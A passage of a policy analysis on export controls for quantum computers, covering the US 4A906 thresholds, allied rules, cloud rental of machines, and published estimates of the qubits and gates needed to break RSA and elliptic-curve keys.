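| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A qubit counts only if it works, can be fully controlled and can take part in a gate with any other qubit. The error is the average for C-NOT gates between neighbouring qubits. BIS reasoned that the number of qubits shows how well a company can engineer a large system, while the error shows how good the qubits are. Larger machines can tolerate more errors because they have more qubits to correct them with. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an online copy of the entry, had the same thresholds in October 2026.

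Exporters need a licence for every destination unless an exception applies. By default, the Bureau of Industry and Security approves sales to close allies and refuses sales to countries in groups D:1 and D:5, both of which include China and Russia. The rule also covers qubit chips, control equipment, cryogenic refrigerators and specially purified silicon. It excludes annealers, which search for low-energy solutions instead of running circuits. D-Wave's Advantage2 annealer has more than 4,400 qubits, over twice the number at which every circuit-based machine is controlled.

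America's allies have adopted similar controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international export control group in which Russia had obstructed updates. *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, published by The Quantum Insider, summarises an analysis of this process by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Six EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, acted first, and EU-wide controls took effect in late 2025. The United Kingdom adopted controls in 2024 and later aligned them with the EU's, and Japan introduced its own. The United States lets exporters ship controlled quantum items without individual licences to some countries with equivalent rules.

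Gaps between countries' export controls mattered during this period. According to The Quantum Insider, Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence to supply equipment to the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. The academy then reportedly bought refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland before Finnish controls had fully taken effect.

### Applying the thresholds

The table applies the US thresholds to two machines on the market and one that IBM plans to build. The error figures are the manufacturers' own.

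| Machine | Qubits | Average error | Limit for its size | Controlled under 4A906? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ Forte Enterprise | 36 | About 0.4% | 0.01% | No |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.08% | 0.01% | No |
| IBM Nighthawk r3 (planned) | 520 | Not announced | 0.4% | Almost certainly |

The error limit changes sharply with the number of qubits. Helios, with 98 qubits, is not controlled because its error is eight times the limit for a machine of that size, but it would be controlled if it had two more qubits of the same quality.

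IBM (2026) announced on 11 November that Nighthawk r3 would accurately run 10,000 operations on 520 qubits. An error rate of 0.4 per cent per operation would mean about 40 mistakes in each run, so the real rate must be much lower. According to *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (Gibson, 2026), IBM plans to link two of these processors in 2027. The current Nighthawk is available now. IBM introduced the design with 120 qubits, and a machine of that size is subject to export controls if its average error is 0.1 per cent or less.

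In April 2025 IonQ classified Forte Enterprise and its newer Tempo system as EAR99, meaning that neither was on the control list. This classification is easy to accept for Forte Enterprise but less clear-cut for Tempo, which IonQ designed with 100 qubits, because the error limit for a machine of that size is 0.1 per cent. In October 2025 IonQ reported an error of 0.01 per cent in a laboratory prototype. If its commercial machines come close to that level, the company will have to classify them again.

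A Chinese company that is not on a restricted list could therefore buy some advanced quantum computers without a licence under 4A906, though other rules might still apply. Renting avoids a hardware control only for machines above the thresholds, and more of these are likely to come on the market in the next year or two.

### Renting the same machine

Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen wants a 520-qubit computer with an error of 0.1 per cent. An American company would need a licence to ship one there, and BIS would presumably refuse. If the computer stays in New York, the laboratory can send it circuits and receive counts without anyone exporting the computer. The same is true if the company lawfully installs the computer in Germany and rents it out from there, although the EU's ban on quantum services would exclude a Russian customer.

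IonQ tells customers that providing cloud services "is not an export-controlled activity", citing the three BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Open Quantum calls this "well-settled regulatory ground". BIS wrote the opinions about ordinary computers, but their reasoning fits quantum services well, because the provider ships no hardware to the customer and the customer learns little about how to build a quantum computer from a table of counts.

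The control list supports the same reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls software and technology for developing or producing qubit chips and control equipment, but its 2024 rule has no general control on software for writing and submitting circuits. As with other cloud services, a provider would still be exporting technology if it sent a customer unpublished details of how to make its qubit chip.

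The providers' wording is a little too broad, because the limits on US persons cover quantum services too. The advisory opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are also less settled than Open Quantum suggests, since BIS described its May 2025 statement on AI training as "an update to previous advisory opinions". Open Quantum last revised its page in August 2026, less than three months before BIS restricted large rentals of AI chips. That rule leaves out quantum computers, so the providers' reading still holds for them unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act and BIS uses the power it grants.

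Some "quantum" jobs do use chips that the November rule covers. Many services offer simulators, which calculate on ordinary hardware what a perfect quantum computer would do. An exact simulation of n qubits normally stores 2^n numbers of 16 bytes each. Simulating 34 qubits this way takes 275 gigabytes, which four H100s can hold. Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed, so the 757 H100s that fit under the November threshold could simulate 41 qubits. A 50-qubit simulation would need 18 million gigabytes, though approximate methods can handle some larger circuits.

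### What rented machines can do

The quantum computers available today are no practical help in breaking codes. Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers and breaks elliptic-curve keys, needs far longer circuits than they can run. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai University used a D-Wave annealer to factor a 22-bit number. A laptop can factor a number that size instantly, and a typical RSA key has 2,048 bits.

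Simulating materials is more promising, because electrons in a material follow the same quantum laws as the qubits. In 2023 IBM and academic researchers used a 127-qubit machine to model a simple magnet, but other groups soon reproduced the results with ordinary computers. In 2025 D-Wave reported that its annealer had simulated magnetic materials in minutes, and estimated that a leading supercomputer would need nearly a million years. Other researchers then matched parts of the work with better methods for ordinary computers. If D-Wave is right about the harder cases, some of the strongest evidence for useful quantum computing comes from annealers, which 4A906 excludes.

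Nuclear physicists have rented quantum computers through the cloud since at least 2018. That year, a team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory used IBM and Rigetti machines to calculate the binding energy of the deuteron, a nucleus with one proton and one neutron, to within a few per cent of the correct value. In 2024 another team used 112 qubits of an IBM machine to simulate particles in a simplified model of the forces inside nuclei.

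This research could eventually improve some of the nuclear data that weapons programmes use, but it is different from weapons simulation. Loading a simulation's data for millions of cells into a quantum computer and reading it out again could cancel any gain in speed. An H100 does 10,000 FP64 operations in less than a billionth of a second, so the 10,000 operations planned for Nighthawk r3 would be valuable only for problems where quantum operations achieve something that ordinary arithmetic cannot. A missile contractor would therefore get much more from renting the H100.

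### How far away is code-breaking?

Running Shor's algorithm on a real key requires error correction, which spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Researchers estimate the resources needed by counting logical qubits and Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates usually take the most resources in an error-corrected calculation.

In the 2019 design by Gidney and Ekerå, the requirements for an RSA key of n bits are:

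logical qubits = 3n + 0.002 × n × log₂ n

Toffoli gates = 0.3 × n³ + 0.0005 × n³ × log₂ n

*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) uses these formulas for comparison. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, they give about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates. Breaking an elliptic-curve key takes fewer of both. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) cites an estimate of 1,175 logical qubits and about 81 million Toffoli gates for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. With 1,425 logical qubits, the number of gates falls to about 64 million. On an ordinary computer, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as hard to break as a 3,072-bit RSA key, but on a quantum computer it would be easier to break than a 2,048-bit RSA key.

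The number of physical qubits needed depends heavily on the hardware. The estimates below come from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). Cat qubits are superconducting qubits designed to make one of the two main types of error very rare.

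| Date of estimate | Hardware | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| November 2026 | Superconducting | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.66 days |
| November 2026 | Superconducting | RSA-2048 | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| March 2026 | Neutral atoms | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
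| March 2026 | Superconducting | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 500,000 | Minutes |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 256-bit elliptic curve | At most 30,000 | 1 hour |
| March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 256-bit elliptic curve | 10,000 to 26,000 | A few days at the upper end |

For standard superconducting machines, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million to one million in seven years. Part of that drop comes from allowing the calculation to run longer. Multiplying qubits by time gives 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and 2.7 million for the one-million-qubit design, so the total work fell by a factor of only 2.5. Still, a government that wanted to control machines capable of code-breaking would have needed a much lower qubit threshold in 2026 than in 2019.

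Lower qubit estimates usually assume hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* discusses a design called Pinnacle that would take nearly a month to break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits, but each qubit would need links to ten others. According to the paper, using half a million qubits with four links each is a better understood and probably more feasible way to attack elliptic-curve keys.

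Most estimates also rely on optimistic error rates. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) used rates that superconducting machines have achieved. Its median estimate of the cost of breaking RSA-2048 was several times higher than the usual figure, and the upper end of the 90 per cent range was about forty times the lower end.

IBM's planned Nighthawk r3 would have about one 1,900th of the million qubits in the latest superconducting estimate. The gap in operations is wider. Even the least demanding of the elliptic-curve circuits needs 64 million Toffoli gates, 6,400 times the number of operations planned for Nighthawk r3, and each Toffoli gate takes many physical operations after error correction. The chip that the French company Alice & Bob put on the cloud in 2024 had only one cat qubit, so cat qubits are closer only in theory.

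Neutral-atom laboratories have come closest in the number of qubits. According to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, they have processed up to 500 qubits with error correction and trapped more than 6,000 atoms. Trapping that many atoms is much easier than computing with them for days.

If a capable machine appeared on the cloud, the provider would have a good chance of noticing an attack. A circuit for Shor's algorithm contains numbers calculated from the key under attack, so the provider could in principle check which key it was. A customer could prevent this with blind quantum computing, but that doesn't yet work at a useful scale. A job to break an RSA key would also stand out for its size and length, though one that broke an elliptic-curve key in minutes would stand out less.

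### Acting early or waiting

Supporters of early controls want to slow rivals before quantum computers become dangerous. Cho and Shagina call this "anticipatory containment", according to The Quantum Insider. By the time a machine can break encryption, other countries may already have the parts and skills to build their own. Early controls make most sense for equipment that only a few companies can make, such as the refrigerators for superconducting machines.

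Huber argued against broad quantum controls in August 2024, two weeks before the US hardware rule. He said nobody knew which type of qubit would succeed, so governments might restrict technologies that never mattered. Many quantum companies are small start-ups that cannot easily afford lawyers or lost sales. He also doubted that the United States was far enough ahead, or controlled enough of the supply chain, to hold China back for more than a decade.

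The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addresses part of his criticism. The United States coordinated with allies, and BIS lets researchers from D:1 and D:5 countries receive controlled quantum technology while working in America, as long as their employers report it. BIS wrote that requiring individual licences would be "devastating" to progress in the field, since temporary residents earn more than half of the relevant American degrees. Letting a Chinese engineer help design a quantum computer in Maryland but forbidding a student in Beijing to run a circuit on it would be a little odd, though BIS knows who the engineer is and may know nothing about the student.

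China's progress since 2024 supports Huber's warning about substitution. Cho and Shagina found that Chinese organisations began factory production of their own refrigerators within two years of the first controls. Wired-Gov's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) makes the same argument about the wider supply chain. This does not prove that the controls failed, because China might have developed these products anyway and its refrigerators may not match the best Western models.

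There is also little evidence of harm to Western companies. The European Quantum Industry Consortium wants faster licensing and easier exports to South Korea, but its paper has no data on how long licences take, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls*.

Delaying restrictions is less risky for cloud access than for hardware, because a provider can cut off customers as soon as a machine becomes dangerous. Until then, customers gain mostly experience and research results. Early restrictions could also reduce young companies' revenue and make open research harder. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, wants the EU to support affordable cloud access to many different quantum computers so that companies can try them out.

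The main risk of waiting is that the law will change too slowly. BIS took more than 17 years after its first cloud opinion to restrict large rentals of AI chips, and a new algorithm can suddenly lower the requirements for code-breaking. Congress could give BIS the power now and leave the threshold for later. A threshold based on logical qubits and the number of operations would fit this danger better than 4A906, which counts physical qubits whether or not they can run a long calculation. A threshold of 500 logical qubits and a million operations, for example, would cover a machine capable of the elliptic-curve attack but exempt Nighthawk r3.
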